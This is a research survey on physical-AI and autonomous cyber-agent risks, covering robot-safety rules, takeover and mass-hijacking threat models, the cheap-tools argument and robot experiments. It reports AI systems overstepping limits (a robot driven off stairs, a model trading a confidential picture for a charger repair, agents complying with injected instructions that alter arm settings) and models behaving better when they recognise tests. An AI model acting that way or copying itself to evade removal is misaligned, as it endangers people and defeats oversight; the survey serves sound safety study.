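Vermeer and colleagues would start with robot design, using a principle from computer security called least functionality. Under this principle, a machine has only the abilities its job requires, and its maker has to justify any others. A gardening robot can be slow, and a robot that never picks anything up doesn't need hands. Makers could also leave out the computing power needed to run a large AGI model.

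Other rules would make robots harder to hijack. A narrow program would steer each robot, and AGI could not write or install a new program without a person's approval. Robots would accept wireless signals only from authorised sources, and software updates only while plugged in at an authorised charging station. If a robot went wrong, a human controller could direct it over an encrypted link. Transmitters around places such as refineries would signal robots to keep away. A failing robot would first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go somewhere safe to shut down.

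These rules conflict in places. Every wireless link that lets a controller stop a robot also gives an intruder something to attack. Updating robots by wire makes it harder to hijack a whole fleet remotely, but it delays urgent repairs to robots that are away from their chargers. An intruder who got a false update into the authorised stations could still reach every robot that used them.

Vermeer and colleagues also propose outlawing armed, generally capable robots with AGI in all civilian settings. They would also outlaw automated operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials without people, unless the benefits justified the extreme risk. Most restrictions would depend on the place. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner could work in a house but not in the Oval Office.

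Mobility, skill and independence also make robots worth buying, so a country that restricts these traits gives up some of the labour that robots would save, and its manufacturers may fall behind foreign competitors. Vermeer and colleagues think few if any comprehensive restrictions would avoid such losses, but they don't estimate how large the losses would be. They are especially worried about China, where many of the leading makers of humanoids are based, because robots from a rival power could be used for spying or sabotage. A strict American ban might therefore weaken American makers and leave the country more dependent on Chinese suppliers.

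Enforcement would also be difficult. A manufacturer could satisfy the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors would struggle to check so many machines. Vermeer and colleagues still want governments to start now, because designs and standards are easier to change before the robots are widespread.

Some of the same researchers then studied how a government would react. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend a response. Such an exercise can reveal gaps in a government's plans, but not whether anyone could start a robot insurgency.

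### Attacks on infrastructure without robots

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, compare losing control of an armed robot to an industrial accident, because the robot eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition and needs repairs. They are more worried about an AI agent that a state builds to plan and carry out cyberattacks by itself, since it uses no ammunition and can copy itself.

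In mid-2025, Dubber and Lazar reviewed the standard stages of a cyberattack and found that AI tools could already carry out all but the last with little or no help. In that last stage, the attacker decides what to do with the access and does it. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent. But they thought the remaining work was mostly joining the parts together reliably, which they considered much easier than building a superintelligence.

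States have reasons to build these agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening those services can coerce an opponent. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. Dubber and Lazar expect rivalry to push states into using such agents before testing them fully. If one escaped, it could copy itself onto computers in many countries, and the surviving copies could replace any that defenders removed. Removing every copy might require rebuilding parts of the world's telecommunications.

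They answer three objections. The first is that AI agents are too brittle. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than the physical world, and that much cruder programs have done great damage. WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs of 2017, caused losses of more than $14 billion without adapting. The second objection is that a large model would be too conspicuous to copy. They point out that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from big organisations without being detected in time. They accept that running one model across distant computers would make it slower and harder to hide, but think engineers could overcome this within a few years. The third objection concerns an international ban, which they doubt anyone could verify, since states can build cyberweapons cheaply and deny having them.

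The claim that disruption could become a catastrophe is less well supported. Dubber and Lazar define a catastrophe by its enormous losses and put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of the scale. The losses they cite from 2017 are financial. They don't estimate how many power stations or waterworks an agent would have to disable, or for how long, before deaths approached the tsunami's. Tests on simulated industrial plants can help answer part of that question. Software also has physical limits, because its copies need electricity. An agent that brought down a power grid would switch off many of the computers it was running on.

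Most of their remedies are familiar. Operators should divide their networks, so that an intruder in a waterworks can't move on to the power supply, and should keep manual controls and paper or other non-digital backups. Many operators have put off these engineering measures because of cost, although they would also help against human hackers. States should not leak such agents or give them to proxy groups, and researchers should think harder before publishing dangerous models.

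### Five threats from physical AI

Benjamin Alt, technical director of an AI institute at the University of Bremen, takes a broader view. Safe AI Germany's *Threat Models & Mitigations from Physical AGI* (2026) announces a talk he gave in April 2026 on five threats. They would require very different amounts of physical control:

- **Asymmetric autonomous violence.** An attacker uses drones or robots to do damage out of proportion to the attacker's own strength. A modest number of machines could be enough.
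- **AI-assisted development of biological weapons.** The machines that matter are in a laboratory, and the pathogen does the rest of the work.
- **Infrastructure capture through self-replication.** Robots build more robots. Control of a few might be enough to begin with, but the robots would later need mines, factories and power.
- **AI-enabled coups.** The machines have to overpower one state, as in the scenarios that Forethought studied.
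- **Embodied emotional manipulation.** A robot presumably works on the feelings of the people around it, so it would need their trust more than it would need force.

The list shows how much "physical AI" can cover, but it doesn't show which threat is most likely. In a blog post of the same title, Alt says a shortage of empirical evidence is holding the subject back.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson develop several of the threats in a post announcing their new research organisation, Convergent Robotics. They worry that robots with access to their own hardware could remove their safety devices. Shutting down a fleet might mean sending people to warehouses, hospitals and private homes. Shutting it down over a permanent network connection would be quicker, but the connection would create security and privacy risks. They also expect dependence on robots to grow slowly, as it already has in warehouses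 and ports where owners have redesigned the space around machines. People would then forget how to do the work, and society could lose the ability to manage without robots even without a hijacking.

Alt wants to test AI models on real hardware because, as he argues with Burns-Mill and Nelson, a model may recognise a simulation as a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Tests with real robots avoid some of this problem, but they are slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically recreate the most dangerous situations, such as a kitchen with a child in it.

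### Taking over many machines at once

Most of these scenarios require AI that doesn't exist yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, AI systems would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Dubber and Lazar assume the smallest advance, since their agent needs to be skilled at hacking but not generally more capable than people.

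The larger scenarios also assume, without testing it, that an attacker could compromise many machines at about the same time. Vermeer and colleagues imagine a flaw shared by many robots that lets an attacker redirect them before the authorities recover control. Dubber and Lazar's scenario relies on billions of connected devices being unevenly defended. An AI that made potent greenhouse gases would need a lot of chemical production equipment, and the hackers in Forethought's scenario would need to control a large part of an army's machines.

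An attacker's chance of taking over many robot fleets depends heavily on whether the fleets share the same flaws. Suppose an attack needs ten fleets, each with a 50 per cent chance of being open to the attacker. If the fleets have nothing in common, the chance of getting all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If they all run the same software and a single flaw would open them all, the chance is 50 per cent. Real fleets fall between these extremes, and an attacker who got only three or four of them might still do serious harm.

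The self-spreading programs of 2017 are some evidence that one attack can reach computers all over the world. But they mainly stopped computers from working, which is easier than making machines do something useful. An attacker can block a road just by halting cars, but to have robots load a lorry together, the attacker must deal with different hands, sensors and batteries, and with machines that may be in the wrong place. AGI in the robots would remove much of this work, because the attacker could give each robot an aim and let it work out the details. This is why Vermeer and colleagues worry so much about AGI in mobile, dexterous robots.

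The attacker must also keep control for as long as the plan takes. An attack on a port might be over in hours. Hunting down the last survivors of a pandemic could take years, during which people could cut the power, block the roads to a charging station or wait for the batteries to run down. Recalling robots from thousands of buildings would be slow, as Alt and his co-authors say, but having the robots so spread out would also make it hard for a hijacker to gather them, repair them and keep them charged.

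The number of machines that share a flaw depends partly on how many suppliers make them. Forethought advises armies to use several suppliers. The same advice would suit civilian buyers, though they would have more kinds of software to secure and would lose some of the savings from mass production.

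## The argument that cheap tools put great harm within more people's reach

The argument is that a tool which gives dangerous skills to many people will also give them to the few who want to use them for harm. Writers made this argument about other technologies long before AI could spread such skills.

### From Joy to Amodei

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he expected to be the most important technologies of the twenty-first century, could let a small group or even one person cause a disaster. In the twentieth century, building a nuclear weapon took very rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes usually needed large operations. Joy thought the newer technologies would require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials, and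 he called the資danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He worried most about things that copy themselves, such as engineered organisms, because they can keep multiplying, while a bomb explodes only once.

Joy kept returning to Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski was not a molecular biologist. This was an early outline of the later argument that someone may be willing to kill strangers but lack the particular skill needed to kill a great many.

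The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea more precise with a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined that physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments might have tried to keep this secret, but other scientists would have rediscovered it. Governments might also have tried to confiscate all the glass, but pieces would have stayed scattered for years, and meanwhile people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that a real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

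Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, and countries can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

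How easy a technology must be to use before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage each use does. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people would need a year to make one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded terrorist group would be more dangerous than it is now. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen in a year that would kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

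The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way. Bostrom's thought experiment can't settle this, because an imaginary invention doesn't show whether real ones tend to increase vulnerability. Amodei offers a reason to expect that AI, at least, will increase it.

Amodei suggests that the ability and the wish to kill on a large scale may even be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today is probably a resourceful, disciplined molecular biologist with a doctorate and a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill many people usually has none of these traits or advantages. Amodei accepts that there are exceptions. Besides Kaczynski, he mentions Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, and Aum Shinrikyo, a cult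 that killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, though Aum tried and failed to produce Ebola, as well as anthrax, under a member trained in virology. Amodei fears that AI could make the loner as skilled as a virologist without giving him any of a virologist's reasons for restraint.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's claim that skilled people rarely want to attack anyone. He replies that only skilled people succeed at attacks that take great skill, even if few skilled people want to attempt them. Crimes that need little ability, such as school shootings, attract a different sort of person. He gives no figures for the correlation between skill and motive, and a handful of famous cases isn't enough to estimate it. But his argument doesn't depend on the correlation, because even if skill and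 motive were unrelated, giving everyone the skill would increase the number of people who have both.

### The argument as a formula

The argument comes down to a multiplication:

*expected successful attacks = people with the motive × share of them able to try × chance of success per attempt*

The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack that would kill many people, 0.1 per cent of them can try, and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.05. If an AI tool raises the share who can try to 1 per cent, there are ten potential attackers instead of one, and the expected number rises to 0.5. Assuming the ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

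| Invented case | People with the motive | Able share | Success per attempt | Expected successful attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the tool** | 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.05 | 5% |
| **Tool raises the able share** | 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 0.5 | 40% |
| **Tool also doubles success** | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 1 | 65% |
| **Defences halve success** | 1,000 | 1% | 2.5% | 0.25 | 22% |
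| **Defences cut success to a tenth** | 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.05 | 5% |
| **Half as many people have the motive** | 500 | 1% | 5% | 0.25 | 23% |

Doubling any one factor doubles the expected number of successful attempts, but some factors have more room to rise than others. The able share starts at 0.1 per cent, so it could rise a thousandfold before everyone with the motive was able to try. The chance of success starts at 5 per cent, so it could rise only twentyfold. In this example, then, a cheap tool could change the able share most. If it raised that share tenfold, defenders would have to cut the chance of success to a tenth of its starting value just to bring the expected number back to its original level.

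The able share is the proportion of people with the motive who also have the ability, and these people may differ from the general public. Suppose 1 per cent of the public had a dangerous skill but only 0.1 per cent of would-be attackers did. A tool that taught the skill to everybody would multiply the number of skilled people by 100 overall and by 1,000 among would-be attackers. If Amodei is right about the correlation, figures for the general public would understate the danger.

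Nobody knows the real values in the formula. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and could not be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. The formula also leaves out how many people each attack would kill. Amodei thinks AI could raise that number too, by helping people who already have expertise do more damage.

This omission explains an apparent conflict with Bostrom, who says that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from easily available weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. In the table, halving the number of people with the motive halves the expected attacks. But Bostrom is estimating the risk that civilisation is devastated, which might take one attack or thousands, depending on the weapon. He treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. If the possibilities are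 spread over four powers of ten, halving the number of people covers about 0.3 of one power, and so prevents devastation in about 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5 per cent, of cases. In the other cases, either enough people remain to cause devastation or there were too few to begin with. Halving their number would still save many lives if each attack was limited in size.

### What AI ability costs

Cheaper AI increases the share of people able to cause great harm only if price is one of the things holding people back. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used three years of results on six benchmarks, or standard tests, to measure how fast the price of reaching a given score fell. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 one year costs $25 the next. For other scores, the price fell between 9-fold and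 900-fold a year, though Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not continue.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, likewise found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. So the most capable models can stay expensive even as the previous year's best performance becomes cheap.

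These trends describe the cost of reaching a fixed test score. It is less clear whether completing a task is getting cheaper. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and a model may use many more tokens on a task than its predecessor did. If the price per token falls to a tenth but the model uses 20 times as many, the bill doubles. *The Price of Progress* cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.23-fold on another. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combined posted prices with the number of tokens that models used on a fixed set of tests, and adjusted for quality. Its overall index rose by 0.31 a year from April 2025, but the uncertainty range ran from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45, so the price per task may have risen or fallen. The main weakness is that the token counts all date from July or August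 2026, and two thirds of the observations apply them to earlier months.

For a would-be attacker, the price of a fixed level of ability is probably the better guide, because an attack requires a certain level of skill and he gains nothing by paying for more. But none of these figures measures how many people the price was keeping out. Someone who wants coaching through one long project may need only an ordinary subscription, and a hundredfold price cut would make little difference to him.

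Low prices matter more to someone who attacks thousands of targets. Suppose a fraud attempt costs $10 and one in 500 succeeds, bringing in $1,000. The average attempt then brings in $2 and loses the fraudster $8. If the cost falls to $1, the average attempt earns him $1, and he has a reason to make as many as he can. The formula would then need another factor for the number of attempts per person, which cheap AI could raise a great deal without making any single attempt more likely to work.

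### How far open-weight models trail

Access depends partly on price. It also depends on how long an ability takes to spread from closed models to open-weight ones, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the developer's safeguards.

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, since January, the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap averaged 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, though the uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had put the average lag at three months and about 7 points, so the open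 models had not been catching up.

The lag also varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI*, by the developer yaroslavvb (2026), uses a different index and measures how much earlier a closed model reached the same score as an open one. The open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which put it 3.4 months behind. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, while the best closed model in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. When closed models improve quickly, an open model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable.

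Based on these averages, a freely downloadable model might gain a dangerous ability about four months after a closed model does, which leaves little time to prepare. But the lag for a particular dangerous ability could be much shorter or longer, because general tests don't measure that ability directly.

### Objections to the argument

One long-standing objection is that information was never the main obstacle. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* cites two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not significantly improve on the internet as a source of information for a biological attack. It suggests that stronger safeguards may lie at later stages, when an attacker has to act on the information. In the formula, suppose the 5 per cent chance of success is a 90 per cent chance of finding correct instructions multiplied by a 5.6 per cent chance of carrying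 them out. A tool that gave perfect instructions would raise the overall chance only to 5.6 per cent.

Amodei replies that web searches always left out certain key steps and a lot of practical know-how, and that by the end of 2023 language models were already providing more than Google for some steps. He is more worried about coaching than about facts, because an AI could guide an average person through a long process over weeks or months and help whenever something went wrong, much as technical support helps someone with a broken computer. If so, the tool would also raise the 5.6 per cent, and doubling that figure would double the chance of success. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might double or triple the likelihood of success in some relevant areas. Trials with people can test whether such gains carry over to real work.

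Advice also leaves practical barriers in place. An AI can't handle a sample or supply the materials, and Aum's failure suggests that even training in virology wasn't enough in the 1990s. Amodei thinks the barrier is much lower now, especially for materials. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make custom genetic material filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. US federal law doesn't require them to screen orders. The study is evidence that screening is weak, though receiving the material is still a long way from having a weapon.

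Amodei wants compulsory screening as well as safeguards on AI models. Bostrom would go further and leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, rather than let anyone buy a synthesis machine. Such controls look more promising against AI-assisted attacks than against the easy nuclear bomb in his thought experiment, whose ingredients were everywhere. As long as an attack needs specialised materials, limiting their supply can keep down the share of people able to carry it out, however good the AI's advice becomes.

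Amodei thinks the best objection is that hardly anyone may want to carry out such an attack. A pathogen could well infect the person who releases it, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit many violent people's military fantasies. A project lasting months may also take more patience than most of them have. In the formula, there might be far fewer than 1,000 people with the motive, and they might give up before trying.

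Amodei considers this flimsy protection, because a motive needs to appear only once. Ideological groups can be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Motives can also spread by imitation. Amodei observes that serial killings were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, with no new technology to explain the change. Bostrom similarly argues that the first nuclear attack by an individual would give other people the idea. Amodei doesn't expect biological attacks to begin as soon as they become widely possible. He is concerned about the combined risk from millions of people over several years. Even if the chance of a successful attack were only 1 per cent a year, it would be nearly 10 per cent over a decade.

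Other critics accept that AI could help attackers but want to count only marginal risk, the risk that AI adds. In the worked example, that is the difference between 0.5 and 0.05 expected attacks, or 0.45. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* applied its six steps for assessing marginal risk to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. It said that those studies were not enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk to society, but it didn't call them wrong.

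The paper then reached opposite conclusions about two cases. It judged that open models added little marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws in 2024, because attackers had long had tools for this and there was no known evidence that they had successfully used open models. It judged that models that turn photographs of real people into sexual images had already added considerable risk. People had been able to make such images in Photoshop for years, but an open model tuned for the purpose made it easy for people with no skill. This case fits the cheap-tools argument well, although the harm is far less severe than mass death. The judgement on software flaws is now old enough to need fresh evidence, which recorded attacks can provide.

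How much risk an open-weight release adds can depend on the baseline. It may add a lot compared with no release at all, but less compared with a closed model whose safeguards attackers often defeat. The framework also covers only dangers people have already thought of, and it has no method for weighing the added risk against the benefits of open models. A low marginal risk is therefore not enough to decide whether a developer should release a model.

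### When cheaper tools favour attackers and when defenders

The last objection is that defenders get the same tools. But an attacker needs only one usable flaw to get into a computer system, while the defender has to deal with all of them. Suppose a system has ten flaws and the defender has a 90 per cent chance of fixing each one in time. The chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If a better tool raises the defender's chance to 99 per cent, the figure falls to just under 10 per cent. Cheap search tools help the attacker while defenders still miss many flaws, but can help the defender more once defenders find almost all of them.

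Defenders have some natural advantages in computing, including better access to their own systems and the ability to monitor them automatically around the clock for signs of an attack. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* cites language models that extend the reach of OSS-Fuzz, a widely used tool that tests software for faults. Its favourable view of defence assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools, that they invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence doesn't shift sharply as models improve. The first two assumptions probably hold for a large software company but may not for a small waterworks, especially when its repairs have to wait for a planned outage.

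Biological attacks are harder to defend against because an infection spreads by itself. To stop it, people must detect it, develop and distribute vaccines and treatments, and coordinate this work across whole populations. Amodei expects much of the damage to come before such a response could start. AI may speed up vaccine design, but it won't speed up factories or clinics as much. He therefore emphasises prevention more for biological attacks. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defence could keep up if people invest in it. He also thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and would certainly not kill as many as biological attacks could.

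It also matters whether defenders or attackers get a tool first. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first or at least soon after. Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, a small version of this is possible. A developer could give a new closed model to software maintainers first, and they would have perhaps four months to find and repair flaws before an open-weight model could do the same search. That might be long enough to fix a web browser, which updates itself, but it would be far too short to stockpile vaccines or replace the controllers in a power station.

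Protection also costs money. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block outputs related to biological weapons, and Amodei says that on some of its models they account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of answering users. A competitor could save that money by leaving them out, while the public would bear the extra risk. Amodei doesn't think any single company can solve this voluntarily, and expects that defence may eventually need legislation.

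When defence comes too late and the materials are everywhere, Bostrom thinks the only general remedy for weapons that individuals could use is for states to stop people while they are still preparing. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which software would monitor for suspicious activity. He offers this as a picture of what very intensive surveillance could look like, and sets aside most of the arguments against it as already well known. Hanson warns against relying too much on governance, and a government with such a system would have enormous power to abuse. AI-assisted attacks don't at present require anything so drastic, as long as controls on materials, safeguards on models and repairs to software can still reduce the share of people able to attack or their chance of success.

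## Experiments with AI that operates or attacks machines

Both threats depend on what AI can do with machines, which researchers can test directly. In some experiments they give a language model a robot and a task, and in others they put a model in a simulated computer network and measure how far it can break in.

### Delivering butter and fetching a ball

Companies such as Google DeepMind split control of a robot between two models. A language model plans the job and interacts with people, and a second model turns each step of the plan into movements of the joints and gripper. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested the planning alone by using a robot with a simple body, a small wheeled machine that could already map a room and avoid obstacles. The language model could drive and turn the robot, take photographs, read the map and exchange messages with people.

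Sharrock and colleagues at the company Andon Labs tested whether models could use a robot to bring someone butter. They split the job into five parts: finding the parcels near the exit, working out which one held butter, noticing that the customer had moved, waiting until the customer had taken the butter, and planning a long route in stages of no more than four metres. A sixth test covered the whole delivery, with a limit of 15 minutes. Each model had five attempts at each test. Three people who didn't know the layout drove the same robot remotely with the same tools.

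The people completed 95 per cent of the tests on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six models, completed 40 per cent, GPT-5 30 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick 7 per cent. No model ever detected that the customer had gone. The models waited properly in 10 per cent of attempts, compared with 67 per cent for people. Grok 4 once announced the delivery and left for its charger six seconds later. During testing, a model drove the robot over the edge of some stairs while trying to photograph them as a warning to people.

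Sharrock and colleagues also put models under pressure by letting the battery run low, making the model believe that its charger was broken, and offering a repair in return for a picture of a confidential document. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, though it may not have understood that the document was confidential.

Each test had five attempts, so a single success raised a score by 20 percentage points. Opus 4.1 scored 60 per cent on the long route, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the robot had drifted round a corner during failed attempts and ended up near its destination. The models all date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to newer ones.

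Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much AI helps people operate a robot. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, Anthropic's language model, while the other had to rely on the internet. Each team had a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with its own program, and finally with no human steering.

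The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest connection method and made no progress until the organisers gave it a hint, which probably reduced the measured uplift. The team without Claude was quicker at writing a steering program and at plotting the robot's position. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. The Claude team once told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

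The experiment had only one team on each side, so it can't separate the effect of Claude from other differences between the teams. Anthropic's staff use Claude every day, so working without it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people.

Claude Opus 4.1, the model of the time, couldn't even connect to the robot on its own. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 in the second phase of *Project Fetch*. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands. Over three trials, Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds on four tasks that had taken the human teams 181 minutes with Claude and 361 minutes without it. It still failed at the last task because, although it could get the robot behind the ball, it couldn't control the push well enough to bring the ball back.

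The comparison is with beginners rather than robotics engineers, but it suggests that one step in hijacking an unfamiliar machine, working out how to communicate with it, is getting easier for AI. A hijacker would also have to get past the owner's security, whereas Claude started with a cable connection to the robot and the researchers' permission.

### Moving the joints or giving the orders

How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on the software between them. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), models commanded robots step by step, wrote control programs, trained new controllers, or gave orders to an existing trained controller. When models moved a simulated arm step by step, they completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. No model ever got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

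These results are close to a best case, because the simulator paused while each model chose its next move. A legged robot needs about 83 corrections a second, and the models could supply only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. They did better when they steered a trained walking controller, as a person would with a joystick. With that controller, Claude Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven tests of navigation and spatial reasoning. This easier method matters more for hijacking, because a hijacked robot would normally come with its own controllers.

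Andon Labs followed Butter-Bench with Drone-Bench, which tests whether a model can make a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. This ability could be used for rescue or for unlawful surveillance. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes the test's five parts: building a map from video, working out where the drone is, flying between rooms, spotting the person and following them. Andon Labs simulated each part to run the tests many times. To pass, a model had to perform as well as software that Andon Labs staff had written with AI coding agents.

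Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models, reaching the pass mark on four of the five parts and missing it only on building the map. On the real drone, it followed the person more closely than the staff's software did, but it couldn't fly between rooms by itself. Errors in its map spread to the later steps, and it flew towards a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. Its four passes therefore greatly overstate how much of the whole job it could do.

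The passes somewhat overstate the models' ability because they are based on the best of ten simulated runs. Fable 5's average run reached the pass mark on only three parts. The drones flew slowly, and the tests covered one floor plan and a few people.

Newer results with robot arms and hands are much better, though the test conditions were generous. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 12 benchmarks. Where demonstrations were available, the model studied them beforehand and wrote itself notes and reusable code. It could also take up to ten times the usual number of steps. Under these conditions it succeeded 87.3 per cent of the time on DexJoCo, a benchmark for dexterous hands, and 81.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a set of tabletop tasks. The extra steps roughly tripled its success on RoboDojo, because the model could often detect a failed movement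 and try another.

The researchers then tried Astra on eight real robot set-ups. It was good at picking up objects from a table, but had trouble with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. Extra steps were much less useful on real robots, because they have to work within safety rules, mechanical limits and time limits. In another simulated test, the clock kept running while Astra reasoned, so its view of the scene could be out of date by the time it acted. It also lost track of side effects, such as a refrigerator it had left open. Even simple tasks took too long and cost too much for commercial use.

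Epoch AI describes similar limits for robots in general. Robots typically work 3 to 10 times more slowly than people, and developers rarely show that a robot trained for one setting can work in another. These limits would hinder an AI that needed robots for upkeep far more than one that used them to cause a brief accident.

### Coding agents with a robot arm

A more competent robot can also do more damage when it follows a bad instruction. *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, the study in which GPT-6 Astra drew a Nazi flag, tested general-purpose coding agents on 36 simulated cases. The agents could read files, emails and web pages, and wrote programs to move a robot arm.

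In 17 cases, a well-meaning user asked for something that the surroundings made dangerous. In one, the user asked the agent to turn on a switch that powered a soldering iron resting on a wooden desk. In eight cases, the user wanted to cause harm. In the other 11, the user's request was harmless, but someone else had planted an instruction in something the agent would read, such as an email or a software update notice. (These counts follow from the study's percentages.) One planted email said that a joint could safely turn only 40 degrees, when the real limit was 320. It was meant to make the agent change the arm's settings, which would stay changed for later users.

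No agent declined a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded run, even when the user's harmful aim was obvious. The table shows how often each model reached an unsafe outcome. "Effort" means how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Well-meaning user | Malicious user | Planted instruction | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra, low effort** | 71% | 50% | 91% | 72% |
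| **GPT-6 Astra, medium effort** | 76% | 63% | 82% | 75% |
| **GPT-6 Astra, high effort** | 94% | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| **GPT-6 Sol** | 100% | 86% | 82% | 91% |
| **GPT-6.1 Terra** | 82% | 71% | 82% | 80% |

No agent refused, so in the remaining cases the agent tried the task and failed. Astra therefore completed fewer of the harmful tasks at low reasoning effort because it was less competent, not because it was more cautious.

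The percentages don't measure how bad the outcomes were, because the study counts a rude word on a whiteboard, a fire hazard and a changed settings file equally. There were so few malicious requests that a single case shifts the percentages for them by at least 12 points. The agent should have stopped in every case, so the study can't show whether a more cautious agent would also refuse harmless jobs.

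*When Coding Agents Get Arms* also ran five tasks on a real arm with Astra, once each, and all five ended in the harmful outcome. In one, the agent tilted a cup of water over a bare memory module that was clearly visible through the arm's wrist camera. Single runs can't give a failure rate, but they show that these mistakes also happen outside the simulator. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) found that models refused 73 per cent of harmful requests when answering in text, but only 18 to 25 per cent when controlling a robot.

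### Simulated attacks on networks and industrial equipment

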